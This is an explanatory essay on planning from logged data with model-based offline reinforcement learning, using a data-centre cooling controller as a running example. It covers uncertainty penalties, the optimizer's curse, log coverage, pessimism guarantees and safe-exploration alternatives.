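# Planning from logged data with learned dynamics and uncertainty estimates: how far it is safe

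## What it means to plan from logged data

Offline planning uses a record of how people or machines have controlled a system to decide how to control it in future. A program fits a model of the system to the record, simulates alternative behaviour in that model and keeps whatever scores best. The program tries nothing on the real system during this process, which is the main reason people call the method safe. Researchers usually call it model-based offline reinforcement learning; reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The method is most attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics, education, health care and autonomous driving as examples.

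One example is a server room with one cooling unit. Chilled water enters the unit through a valve, and opening the valve wider gives more cooling but uses more energy. For a year, operators set the valve by hand while a computer recorded the sensor readings, valve position and power drawn every five minutes. The owner now wants an automatic controller that uses less energy than the operators did without letting the servers overheat. The controller's designer can learn only from this fixed record of about 105,000 entries, called the *log*.

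### States, actions, rewards and returns

The *state* is the description of the system used to choose an action. Here it consists of the air temperatures in the room, the temperature of the incoming water and the electrical load of the servers. The *action* is how far to open the valve. After each action, the system moves to the next state and produces a *reward*, a single number that scores the step.

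The designer of a cooling plant's reward has to put energy and heat on one scale. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for a commercial data centre in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward starts from a constant and subtracts four weighted terms: the cube of each fan's speed (fan power grows with the cube), each valve's opening, and two smooth penalties, one that rises as the air in front of the servers passes a temperature threshold and one that does the same for the air leaving a cooling unit. The weights set how much extra warmth the controller allows for a given energy saving. For a room with 11 cooling units, an action consists of 22 numbers and a state of about 80.

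A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the log. In the example, this policy is a mixture, since the day and night shifts will have had different habits.

A good policy has to do well over hours and not only at the next reading, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

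G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead counts for 89% of an immediate one, and a reward a day ahead for less than 6%. Suppose that nearly closing the valve gives rewards of −1, −1 and −10, because the room overheats at the third step, while a moderate opening gives −2 each time. With γ = 0.9 the returns are −10.0 and about −5.4, so the moderate opening is better, even though its first two rewards are lower. Since chance may affect both the system and the policy, the aim is the highest *expected* return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

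The standard mathematical framework for this problem is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the distribution of starting states, the reward function, the discount factor and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, earlier history does not help predict what comes next. A log of single temperature readings would break this assumption, because a reading of 24 °C does not show whether the room is warming or cooling. Adding the last few readings to the state would largely fix this. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that most offline work treats its observations as complete states.

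### Learning with and without new trials

In *online* reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the next state and the reward, adjusts its policy and acts again. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes an online controller for a data centre's fans and valves that learned a linear model of the cooling dynamics by exploring randomly within safe limits. *Off-policy* methods can also reuse data from earlier policies, but they normally keep collecting more. *Offline* learning uses only the logged data. Some papers call it "batch" reinforcement learning, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that this term can also refer to methods that gather new data between batches.

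The goal in every case is a policy with a high return on the real system, but an offline learner cannot correct its mistakes by trying them out. If an online learner wrongly rates a 10% valve opening as sufficient, it tries 10%, the temperature climbs and the next update removes the mistake. An offline learner carries the same mistake into service. Levine and colleagues describe the difficulty as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the operators must at some point do something they did not do, and the log does not record the result. Offline learning therefore deliberately breaks the usual machine learning assumption that the cases a model meets in use will resemble its training cases.

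A log's *coverage* is the extent to which it contains the states and actions that a new policy would visit. An *out-of-distribution action* is one that the log rarely or never contains in a given state. Zhan and colleagues found that cooling logs had quite narrow coverage because conventional controllers had generated them. Engineers with access to the live plant also find logs hard to learn from. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists learning from offline data among the challenges of cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, which saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two sites.

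### Imitation, action values and dynamics models

The simplest use of a log is imitation. *Behaviour cloning*, the most direct form, trains a policy to predict what the operators did in each state. It needs no rewards and makes sense if the operators were experts, but otherwise it copies their bad habits along with the good ones. A cloned policy that errs in 1% of the states the operators visited may make far more than one mistake in 100 steps, because a mistake can lead to a state they never reached, where the 1% figure no longer applies and the errors may continue to the end of the run. Levine and colleagues cite a theorem that, for an error rate ε and H steps, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε, up to a constant factor. The bound would grow only as Hε if the learner could collect correct actions in the states it reaches. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, ignoring constants,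 the first bound is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing in a run of 100 steps, and the second is 1.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can in principle do better than the people whose actions were logged. Prudencio and colleagues explain that it can separate good behaviour from bad and join pieces of good behaviour. If one operator handled mornings well and another handled hot afternoons well, a learned policy may combine the two even though no day in the log shows both.

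*Model-free* methods commonly do this by learning *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

and the program adjusts its estimate of Q until the two sides roughly agree on the logged transitions. Such a method never predicts a temperature, only how much reward will follow. Its weak spot is the maximum on the right-hand side, which runs over all actions, including those that no operator ever took in state s′. A value that is too high there raises the estimate for s, and then the estimates for the states that lead to s.

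*Model-based* methods learn a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to prefer these methods when the log is fixed: every transition helps to train the model even where rewards are rare, and predicting the next state is ordinary supervised learning, which is more stable than updating value estimates from other value estimates. The model also remains useful if the objective changes. If the price of electricity doubles, for example, the room still responds to the valve as before.

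Some systems combine the approaches. Zhan and colleagues trained a dynamics model and used its internal representation of states and actions to learn action values. Their controller cut cooling energy by 14–21% over 2,000 hours of experiments in a production data centre, without breaking a safety or operational limit. This is good evidence that a cooling log can yield a usable controller, but weaker evidence for controllers that rely on simulation in the model.

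### From the log to a controller

The model-based route has four steps.

1. Learn the dynamics. The program fits the model so that its predicted next states, and usually its predicted rewards, match the ones in the log.
2. Estimate the uncertainty. For each state and action the program computes a number u(s, a) that should be large where the model is likely to be wrong. A common source is disagreement within an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same log.
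3. Plan, or train a policy, in the model. A candidate policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the next input. Such a sequence of simulated steps is a *rollout*. Many methods score each step with a reduced reward, r(s, a) − λu(s, a), in which the *penalty strength* λ sets the price of a unit of uncertainty. Scoring poorly known behaviour lower in this way is called *pessimism*.
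4. Deploy. The chosen policy, or the planner itself, now controls the real system for the first time.

*VIPO* (2025) lists several ways to get decisions from the finished model. In practice, the main difference is whether the system searches at decision time or trains a policy beforehand. A controller that searches, usually by *model-predictive control*, might simulate 1,000 valve schedules for the next two hours, apply only the first setting of the best one, read the sensors five minutes later and search again. The alternative is to use a large number of rollouts to train a policy that maps each state directly to an action. Yu and colleagues took this approach, starting short rollouts from logged states, storing the simulated steps and training the policy on simulated and logged steps together.

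Search can use a new temperature limit immediately, but the model has to run fast enough for live use. A trained policy runs quickly, and engineers can examine it before they install it, but a new objective usually requires retraining. Both methods are vulnerable to a faulty model. As Levine and colleagues point out, they depend on the model's predictions for the states and actions that look best, and those may be far from any in the log.

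### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

A dynamics model whose errors are small and average out to zero can still mislead a planner. Suppose ten valve schedules each have a true return of −100, and the model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The planner picks the schedule with the highest score, which averages about −92. With 100 schedules, the highest score averages about −87, and with 1,000, about −84. The model is equally accurate in each case, but a wider search tends to find larger overestimates.

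This is the *optimizer's curse*, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces it to Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the expected value of the highest score is at least as high as the highest expected score.

If the schedules are equally good, the planner's forecast is wrong but its choice does no harm. The problem is more serious when the model's errors differ in size. For example, five of the ten schedules might resemble what the operators did, giving model errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other five lie outside the log and give errors with a standard deviation of 10. One of the unfamiliar five then gets the top score about 95% of the time. Even if the unfamiliar schedules are worse, with a true return of −105, one of them still gets the top score nearly 80% of the time.

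When the errors are in a dynamics model, this effect is called *model exploitation*. The planner chooses behaviour that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. In the server room, a model fitted to a log with no openings below 20% may extrapolate that the room hardly warms at 5%, and a planner minimising energy use will then choose that setting. Yu and colleagues stress that the problem is especially serious offline, where no further data will correct the model.

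Better modelling does not reliably remove the bias. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the assignment of refugees to cities, a problem with no long chain of steps. They constructed a synthetic data set in which no policy could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. The usual procedure, which optimises the assignments against a predictive model and then also evaluates them with a model, gave estimated gains of around 60%. They also proved that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate and well calibrated on historical data and the policy is chosen and evaluated on separate samples. Separate samples correct for lucky noise, as in the ten-schedule example, but not for systematic bias, such as the tendency of a regularised model (one restrained from fitting noise)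 to pull its estimates towards zero where data are thin. The return that a policy earns in the model that produced it is therefore weak evidence of how good an offline planner is.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The penalty in the third step of the pipeline can help only if it falls on predictions for which the model has little relevant data. That requires distinguishing between *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of relevant data, and *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is randomness in the system itself that more data would not reduce.

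Suppose the server load fluctuates, so that the temperature five minutes after any given action varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. If the log holds 900 comparable cases with the valve at 40%, the standard error of the average outcome is 0.3/√900, or 0.01 °C. With four cases at 90%, it is 0.15 °C. More records at 90% would reduce that standard error but not the 0.3 °C spread in individual outcomes. Where the log has no comparable cases, the formula is undefined and the prediction relies on extrapolation.

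A penalty against model exploitation should depend on epistemic uncertainty. If it depends on aleatoric uncertainty, the planner may avoid a familiar setting merely because the load varies a lot there, and accept an unfamiliar one for which the model predicts a steady temperature. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes penalties on epistemic uncertainty, measured for example by the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions, as typical of existing methods. In practice the two kinds are easy to mix. Yu and colleagues based their penalty on the variance that the learned model itself predicts, and a network learns that variance largely from the scatter of outcomes in the log. An owner may also want to avoid scatter itself, if an occasional hot spell would ruin the servers, but that is a preference about risk and should be included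 in the reward.

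## Decide whether learning offline makes the task safer

People who learn offline for safety assume three things: trial and error involves trying bad actions, the log already exists, and engineers can examine the finished policy before it controls anything. All three assumptions hold fairly well in the server room. But they support a narrower conclusion than "the controller is safe", and some tasks have better alternatives to learning offline.

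### The argument, premise by premise

An online learner tries a 10% valve opening and discovers that it overheats the room. Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a program learning by trial and error will naturally try dangerous behaviour sometimes. How serious this is depends on the field. Levine and colleagues imagine a policy that chooses tests and treatments for patients. They expect that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained version, and say that using a partly trained one would be "out of the question". An exploring car could endanger its passengers, while a poor advertising policy loses money. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) adds the example of industrial automation, where an expert has to oversee exploratory actions. In data centres, the risk is especially high early in live exploration,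 according to *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023).

This premise is strongest for a learner that starts with no prior knowledge. A controller with a built-in rough physical model of the room does not have to close the valve completely to find out what happens. The ideal in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for measuring safety during learning, is a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

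The log carries no such risk, because the operators produced it during their ordinary work, with alarms on and authority to step in. Fitting a model to it exposes nobody to new risk. This holds only if the log is a by-product of that work. Levine and colleagues describe robot data that researchers collected on purpose, including a set of more than 500,000 grasp attempts. If the owner of the server room asked the operators to spend a month on unusual valve settings to enrich the log, that month would be live exploration.

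Offline training also ends before the policy acts, so an engineer can inspect the finished policy first. The engineer can run it on a thousand logged states and reject it if it closes the valve on a hot afternoon. An online learner keeps changing its policy, so any inspection soon goes out of date. Inspection catches actions that an expert already knows are bad. It helps much less with a setting of 18% where the room needs 22%, because the log does not contain the outcome, and the expert's judgment and the model's prediction are both guesses.

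### Safe training and safe service

Together, the three premises show that the learning itself harms nobody, but not that the policy will behave well afterwards. A planner with a badly wrong model still satisfies them, because it explores nothing, uses an existing log and outputs a finished policy. Kidambi and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell that planning in a model learned from fixed data, without further safeguards, can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

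To compare algorithms, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the return of the final policy, whether that policy respects its safety limits, and the average safety cost over all of training. This separates safety during training from the safety of the final policy. Offline learning has zero safety cost during training because the learner takes no actions in the environment, but it does not guarantee that the final policy respects its limits.

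Which controller is safer can depend on whether we count only the harm done in training or all the harm over the controller's life. Suppose an online learner overheats the room 12 times in its first weeks, corrects most of its errors, and then overheats it once a year. An offline controller causes no overheating in training but four episodes a year after that. The totals are equal after four years, and from then on the offline controller has the worse record. The lifetime total is the better measure if an episode is a brief warm spell, but if one episode can destroy the servers, the 12 early ones may be unacceptable whatever follows.

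### Objections and replies

The most common objection to learning offline is that nothing corrects the model's mistakes before the policy goes into service. This also makes the uncertainty estimate more important. Levine and colleagues explain that a learner that can explore needs only a range of possibilities that includes good behaviour, even if much of the range is bad, because trials will show which behaviour is good. An offline learner needs an estimate that directly measures how far to trust a prediction, which they call "a much higher bar".

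A penalty on uncertainty keeps the planner near the behaviour in the logged data only to the extent that the uncertainty estimate is good. Learning can also continue after deployment. Prudencio and colleagues note that a policy trained offline is likely to be a safer and cheaper starting point for online tuning than a random one. That is a sensible plan, but it means the system no longer learns without trials.

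A related objection is that the first deployment is the first real test, but engineers can make that test smaller. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controlling the liquid cooling of data centres, describes moving a new controller from simulation to tests with real control hardware, and then to "shadow mode", in which it computes decisions from live sensor readings but does not carry them out. The new controller then takes over in phases. In shadow mode, engineers can see what it would do in current conditions but not how the room would respond, because the existing controller is still moving the valves.

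The supervision that made the log safe to collect can also make it less useful. A careful operator opens the valve well before the room overheats, so the log of a well-run room may contain no overheating, and the model's estimate of where it begins is then a guess. Levine and colleagues observe that logs with a broader range of behaviour are generally easier to learn from. Medical records can mislead in the opposite direction. They lean towards serious cases, and a naive learner may infer that drugs cause death because healthy people do not take them. The usual remedy is again pessimism, which keeps the planner close to what the operators did, so safety depends less on predicting where the danger starts. The planner also saves less, because it stays close to the operators' wasteful habits too.

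Finally, collecting the log may itself have involved harm, since records from hospitals or cars can include deaths and crashes. Leaving existing records unused would not undo that harm, but it matters when comparing methods for a new task. For example, an offline method that has to wait for two years of accident reports is not obviously less harmful than an online method that would have caused fewer accidents.

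### What live exploration has cost

The case for avoiding live trials also depends on how much damage and human work they involve, and published robot trials involved less than the examples from medicine suggest. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a small four-legged robot for which an earlier system had needed hundreds of human interventions in a single run. Falls can damage its motors, and each reset takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole trial. They limited how far the body could tilt and had the robot alternate between walking forwards and backwards to keep it in its training area. Two of three runs then needed no intervention, and the third needed two. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, including the time people spent setting it upright.

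Another, more mundane problem is that robots can collide during training. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started with several robots in one space, but switched to one robot two-fifths of the way through because collisions were becoming more likely.

These researchers chose systems on which they could tolerate failures, so their figures are a poor guide to intensive care or motorway driving. For a particular task, the most useful number is how much harm occurs before the learner becomes competent. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports this for walking robots as "falls-to-success", the number of falls before the average reward passes a threshold and stays above it.

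### The alternatives and what they assume

| Approach | What has to be true | Use of the real system during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Offline planning | The log covers what the new policy will do, or the uncertainty estimate is high where it does not | None |
| Constrained or shielded exploration | Someone can express the hazard as a cost or a limit, and the learner has a safe place to start | Continuous, within limits |
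| Physics simulator | The simulator is accurate in the conditions that matter, including dangerous ones | None |
| Imitation | The operators acted well, and the copy stays in states like theirs | None |
| Alternating batches | Each interim policy is safe enough to run for a whole batch | A few long periods |

*Constrained* exploration gives safety its own number. Each step produces a cost c as well as a reward, and the learner maximises the expected return subject to a budget d:

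E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Ray and colleagues prefer this to a single reward that combines performance and safety, such as Zhan and colleagues' cooling reward, because a designer cannot tell before training which weights will give the desired level of safety. But *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that individual violations can still occur, because the budget applies to an average. In the server room, a budget averaging six seconds of overheating a day would permit one 36-minute episode every year.

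A *shield* instead blocks individual actions that break a rule. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields as filters with predefined constraints, so somebody has to know the rule in advance. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a safety layer can slow learning, particularly at the start, and that estimating unknown constraints from data may restrict exploration further. Correcting actions can still work well. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports on a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and had its unsafe actions corrected. It had far fewer thermal violations than controllers that relied on reward penalties, and still saved substantial power.

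*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method built around a trusted but cautious fallback policy. Before taking an action proposed by the new policy, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if it takes that action and then switches to the fallback. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action; otherwise, the fallback takes over. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the new policy continues when the forecast is 5, but the fallback takes over when it is 7.

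The new policy learns from rollouts in a dynamics model. Uncertainty raises the forecast cost, which protects the system, but it also adds a bonus to the reward, which encourages the learner to try actions it can learn from. This bonus doesn't help an offline planner, which will never see the outcomes of those actions.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the fallback's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. In a separate simulated task, they trained the fallback offline on two million logged steps, using the method of Yu and colleagues, and SOOPER improved on it without breaking the constraint. This is good evidence for combining the two approaches. However, the proof of safety assumes a fallback that is safe with high probability, a calibrated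 model, known limits on how sharply the system responds, and separate episodes with a reset after each, which is possible for a race car but not for a server room in use.

Such methods still depend on uncertainty estimates. SOOPER, for example, measures uncertainty by disagreement in an ensemble, as many offline planners do. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the safety constraint to hold in each of a finite set of sampled dynamics models. The paper proves that, under regularity conditions, this method is safe with high probability throughout learning, and also reports tests on real robots. Agreement among the sampled models offers little protection if they are all wrong in the same way.

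In a *physics simulator*, an engineer can shut the valve and watch the temperature climb, a failure that no careful operator's log would show. *LC-Opt* uses a simulator that its developers checked against the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer, because comparing new controllers on the live machine would be infeasible and too expensive. Ray and colleagues expect that many problems, especially those involving people or very complex systems, will lack an accurate enough simulator. Errors can also go unnoticed until the controller is in use. The *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) project trained its robot's controllers in simulation and recorded 38 falls on real ground, with two hardware failures. Where the physics is smooth and well understood, learning may be unnecessary. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes classical gradient-based optimisation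 as well suited to such cooling systems.

Imitation is often more useful as a starting point than as the finished policy, because its errors compound. One example is the cooling controller whose unsafe actions were corrected.

Alternating between collecting a batch of data and retraining lies between offline and online learning. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) counted how many different policies a method runs while collecting data. Standard online methods ran hundreds to millions. The paper's method, BREMEN, collects a large batch of data with one policy, then retrains an ensemble of dynamics models on all the data so far. It clones the policy that collected the latest batch, improves the clone in the learned models while limiting the size of each update, and runs the result to collect the next batch.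 BREMEN learned simulated walking and running tasks with only 5–10 policies.

That greatly reduces the number of policies somebody has to check, which Matsushima and colleagues consider necessary before each deployment. It does not necessarily reduce exposure, because each batch held 100,000 or 200,000 steps, and a leading online method learned from fewer steps in total. The first batch also came from a random policy. In the server room, 200,000 five-minute steps would take almost two years, so a practical version would need much shorter batches and a first policy trained offline. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved lower bounds on the number of deployments for a simplified class of systems, but left their safe variant largely to future work.

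### Questions that decide the choice

The choice between live and offline learning depends partly on whether people can undo a mistake. If an error requires only a 12-second reset, live learning may be the quickest and most reliable option. If an error can kill a patient, even a short period of free exploration is too dangerous. Ray and colleagues warn that reversibility is only a rule of thumb, because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as a successful operation, as well as bad ones.

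A fallback controller that people trust makes safe online exploration possible. It also makes the first deployment of an offline policy much less dangerous, because it can take over if the policy fails. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* notes that rule-based cooling controllers, for example, have kept data centres within their temperature range for many years.

The choice depends partly on whether the system changes. If the owner replaces half the servers in a room, last year's log no longer matches the room, and an offline policy will not adapt until someone retrains it on new data. Online learners can adapt, but their safety checks also go out of date. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends checking cost estimates, uncertainty bounds and routes back to safety against current conditions before exploring further, and pausing if no trial is safe. Frequent changes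 favour short batches with a check before each one.

Learning offline is more likely to make the task safer if the log already exists and someone can state the hazard as a limit. If people would have to run risky trials to create the log, learning offline loses much of its advantage over learning online. A temperature limit is easy to write down, but "do not harm the patient" is not.

For the server room, the answers favour starting offline. A log already exists, brief warm spells are reversible, the hazard can be stated as a number, and the valve can still be run the old way. The first policy should run for short supervised periods, with retraining between them, because learning offline will not have tested it on the real valve.

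## Check what the log covers

Even a full year of server-room records contains little about other valve settings if the operators kept the valve at 40% most of the time. The designer can find many such gaps before fitting a model by counting how often each setting appears. Other faults don't show up in the counts, and a longer log of the same kind would not reveal them.

### Coverage as a ratio

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage by comparing two distributions. The *visitation distribution* of a policy π is the share of its time that it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted in the same way as later rewards:

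d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The *data distribution* μ(s, a) is the share of log entries with that combination. The *concentrability* of π is the largest ratio between the two:

C^π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

It equals 1 if the policy visits everything exactly as often as the log does, and is infinite if the policy does anything the log lacks.

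Suppose the server room has only two states, normal and warm. Of the log's entries, 70% are normal with the valve at 40%, 5% are normal with the valve at 20%, 24% are warm with the valve at 80%, and 1% are warm with the valve at 40%.

| Policy | Time in normal / warm state | Concentrability |
|---|---|---|
| 40% when normal, 80% when warm | 80% / 20% | 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.1 |
| 20% when normal, 80% when warm | 60% / 40% | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 |
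| 40% always | 50% / 50% | 0.50 / 0.01 = 50 |
| 5% when normal, 80% when warm | 30% / 70% | infinite |

In the guarantees that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove, the possible shortfall in return generally grows with √(C/N), where C is the concentrability and N is the number of entries. A policy with a concentrability of 12 therefore needs about 12 times as much data as one with a concentrability of 1 for the same guarantee. For the second policy, the 105,000 entries in a year's log are equivalent to about 8,750 entries at a concentrability of 1, and for the third, about 2,100. These figures are optimistic because the theory assumes that entries are independent, whereas consecutive five-minute readings are nearly identical.

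### Covering one good policy or all policies

Older guarantees for offline learning required a finite ratio for every possible policy. The last row of the table alone violates that requirement. A log from a cooling plant like the one Zhan and colleagues controlled, with 22 numbers in each action, could not realistically meet it. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be over four million combinations, about 40 times the number of entries in a year's log. Meeting the requirement would also involve live exploration, because operators would have to run bad settings on purpose.

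Covering one good policy is much easier, because the log only has to contain what that policy does. A log from excellent operators covers their policy with a ratio of 1, even if it contains no other behavior.

Imitation may be the better method when most of the logged actions are good. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this for a problem with a single decision. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, the error from copying the most common action shrinks exponentially as the log grows, while the error bound for their pessimistic method shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged actions. If the best action makes up less than half, copying can fail completely. The designer usually does not know how often the best action appears in the log.

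With continuous temperatures, exact repeats almost never occur, and the ratio can become too large to be useful. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, replace it with a ratio of model errors. For each candidate model, they divide its error where the policy goes by its error on the log, then take the largest ratio. This can be small even if the policy goes where the log has no entries. For example, if cooling rises in a straight line with the valve opening, entries at 30% and 80% determine the cooling at 50%, but this estimate can be wrong if the relationship is actually curved.

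### Two rooms with the same log

Two hypothetical server rooms respond identically to every opening of 20% or more. In both rooms, the operators never went below 20%, and their best setting gives a reward of −2. In room A, a 10% opening still cools the servers and gives −1. In room B, the flow collapses at 10%, the servers overheat and the reward is −10.

Both rooms can produce the same log, and ten more years of records from the same operators would not help tell them apart. A program that receives this log computes the same model, uncertainty estimate and policy for either room. If the policy opens the valve to 10%, it gains 1 in room A and loses 8 in room B. Choosing at random does not help much. A program that picks 10% with probability p falls short of the best action by an average of 1 − p in room A and 8p in room B, so it cannot guarantee an average shortfall below 8/9 in both.

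Any uncertainty estimate for the 10% setting therefore rests on an assumption about how the system behaves beyond the data. The assumption may come from physics, such as a known minimum flow for the valve, or from the way a neural network happens to extrapolate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that, for systems with a linear structure, no method can remove the shortfall that results when the log covers the best policy poorly.

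### Planning without pessimism

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the obvious approach: fit a model to a batch of data, find the best policy in that model and run it. They work with costs, so lower is better. For the learned policy π̂ and any comparison policy π′, they prove that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½(C^π̂ + C^π′) · H · ε_model

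J is the expected total cost, ε_plan measures how far the planner fell short of π′ within the model, and ε_model is the model's average error on the kind of data in the log. H equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the costs.

With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900 and the total cost cannot exceed 100. If the average model error is 0.001, planning is perfect, and both policies have a concentrability of 1.1, the learned policy's total cost is at most about 11 higher than the comparison policy's. If the learned policy's concentrability is 50 instead, the bound rises to about 253, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum total cost.

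Ross and Bagnell regard C^π′ as unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that operates mostly where data are scarce. The drawback is C^π̂, because the designer does not know the learned policy in advance and model exploitation drives that policy towards regions the log covers poorly. If the log comes from running an existing controller, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than that controller. The bound is tight, so in some systems the loss is as large as the bound allows.

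The same weakness appeared in their tests on a simulated helicopter. They gave the batch method data from three sources: random variations around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the expert with added noise. In each of two hovering tasks, the method performed well with only one of the three. An iterative method that took half of its new data from its own latest policy eventually did well with all of them. This remedy requires live runs, so an offline planner cannot use it.

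### What pessimism guarantees

With a pessimistic method, the bound doesn't depend on how well the log covers the learned policy. Uehara and Sun give a short proof. Suppose a method gives every policy a score that is never above its true return and picks the policy with the highest score. The chosen policy's true return is at least its score, which is at least the score of any comparison policy. So if the operators' true return is −100 and their pessimistic score is −108, the chosen policy returns at least −108. The chosen policy can be worse than the comparison policy by at most the gap between the comparison policy's true return and its score, which is small if the log covers the comparison policy well.

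Uehara and Sun keep every candidate model that fits the log nearly as well as the best one, and score each policy by its lowest value under any of these models. Jin and colleagues subtract an uncertainty Γ(s, a) from the estimated value of each action a in state s. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, the chosen policy's value falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the sum of Γ along the best policy's path. The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL rest on a similar argument.

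Rashidinejad and colleagues consider a single decision in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and each of the others gives 1 with probability ¼ and otherwise 0. Suppose there are ten actions and the log has 1,000 entries, 950 of them for the best action, while one of the others appears once and happened to give 1. Choosing the action with the highest average reward would select that lucky action. They subtract a penalty of √(ln(2A/δ) / 2n) from each average, where A is the number of actions, n is how often the log contains the action and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.07 for the best action and 2.2 for the lucky one, so their scores are 0.43 and −1.2.

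Their penalty for an action missing from the log is the whole range of possible rewards, so it requires no assumption about that action. In the two-room example, a method with this penalty would reject the 10% opening, avoiding the disaster in room B but giving up a gain of 1 in room A.

A neural network's uncertainty estimate has no such guarantee, because Γ must bound the error everywhere, including where nobody can check it. Uehara and Sun also assume that the true system is among the candidate models. Jin and colleagues assume "compliance", meaning that the log comes from the system the policy will control and that the Markov assumption holds for the recorded states. Real logs often violate compliance.

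### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also make a policy safe for a reason that has little to do with the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on logs whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or negated true rewards. In a simulated hopping task, these policies often beat both the behaviour policy and behaviour cloning, and they kept the robot upright for longer.

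Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A sufficiently pessimistic method in effect maximises the logged reward while staying within the log's states and actions over the long term. In the hopping task, a record ends when the robot falls, so a policy can stay within the log for a long time only by keeping the robot upright. Behaviour cloning lacks this property because it copies each action without accounting for where it leads.

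Whether a policy trained on wrong rewards still behaves well depends on the log as well as on pessimism. Li and colleagues prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal if policies that stay within the log and score well on the wrong reward also score well on the true one. For safety alone, it is enough that the log covers only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within it. In a running task where every record, good or bad, lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or its clone. Training on logs that mixed many behaviour policies also required better rewards, because there were many ways to stay within those logs. Wider coverage can therefore raise the best achievable return but also make a badly designed reward more harmful.

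In a separate safety benchmark, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. In results they call preliminary, these methods performed comparably to the best specialised method for each task, although their policies were less safe in tasks that involved circling.

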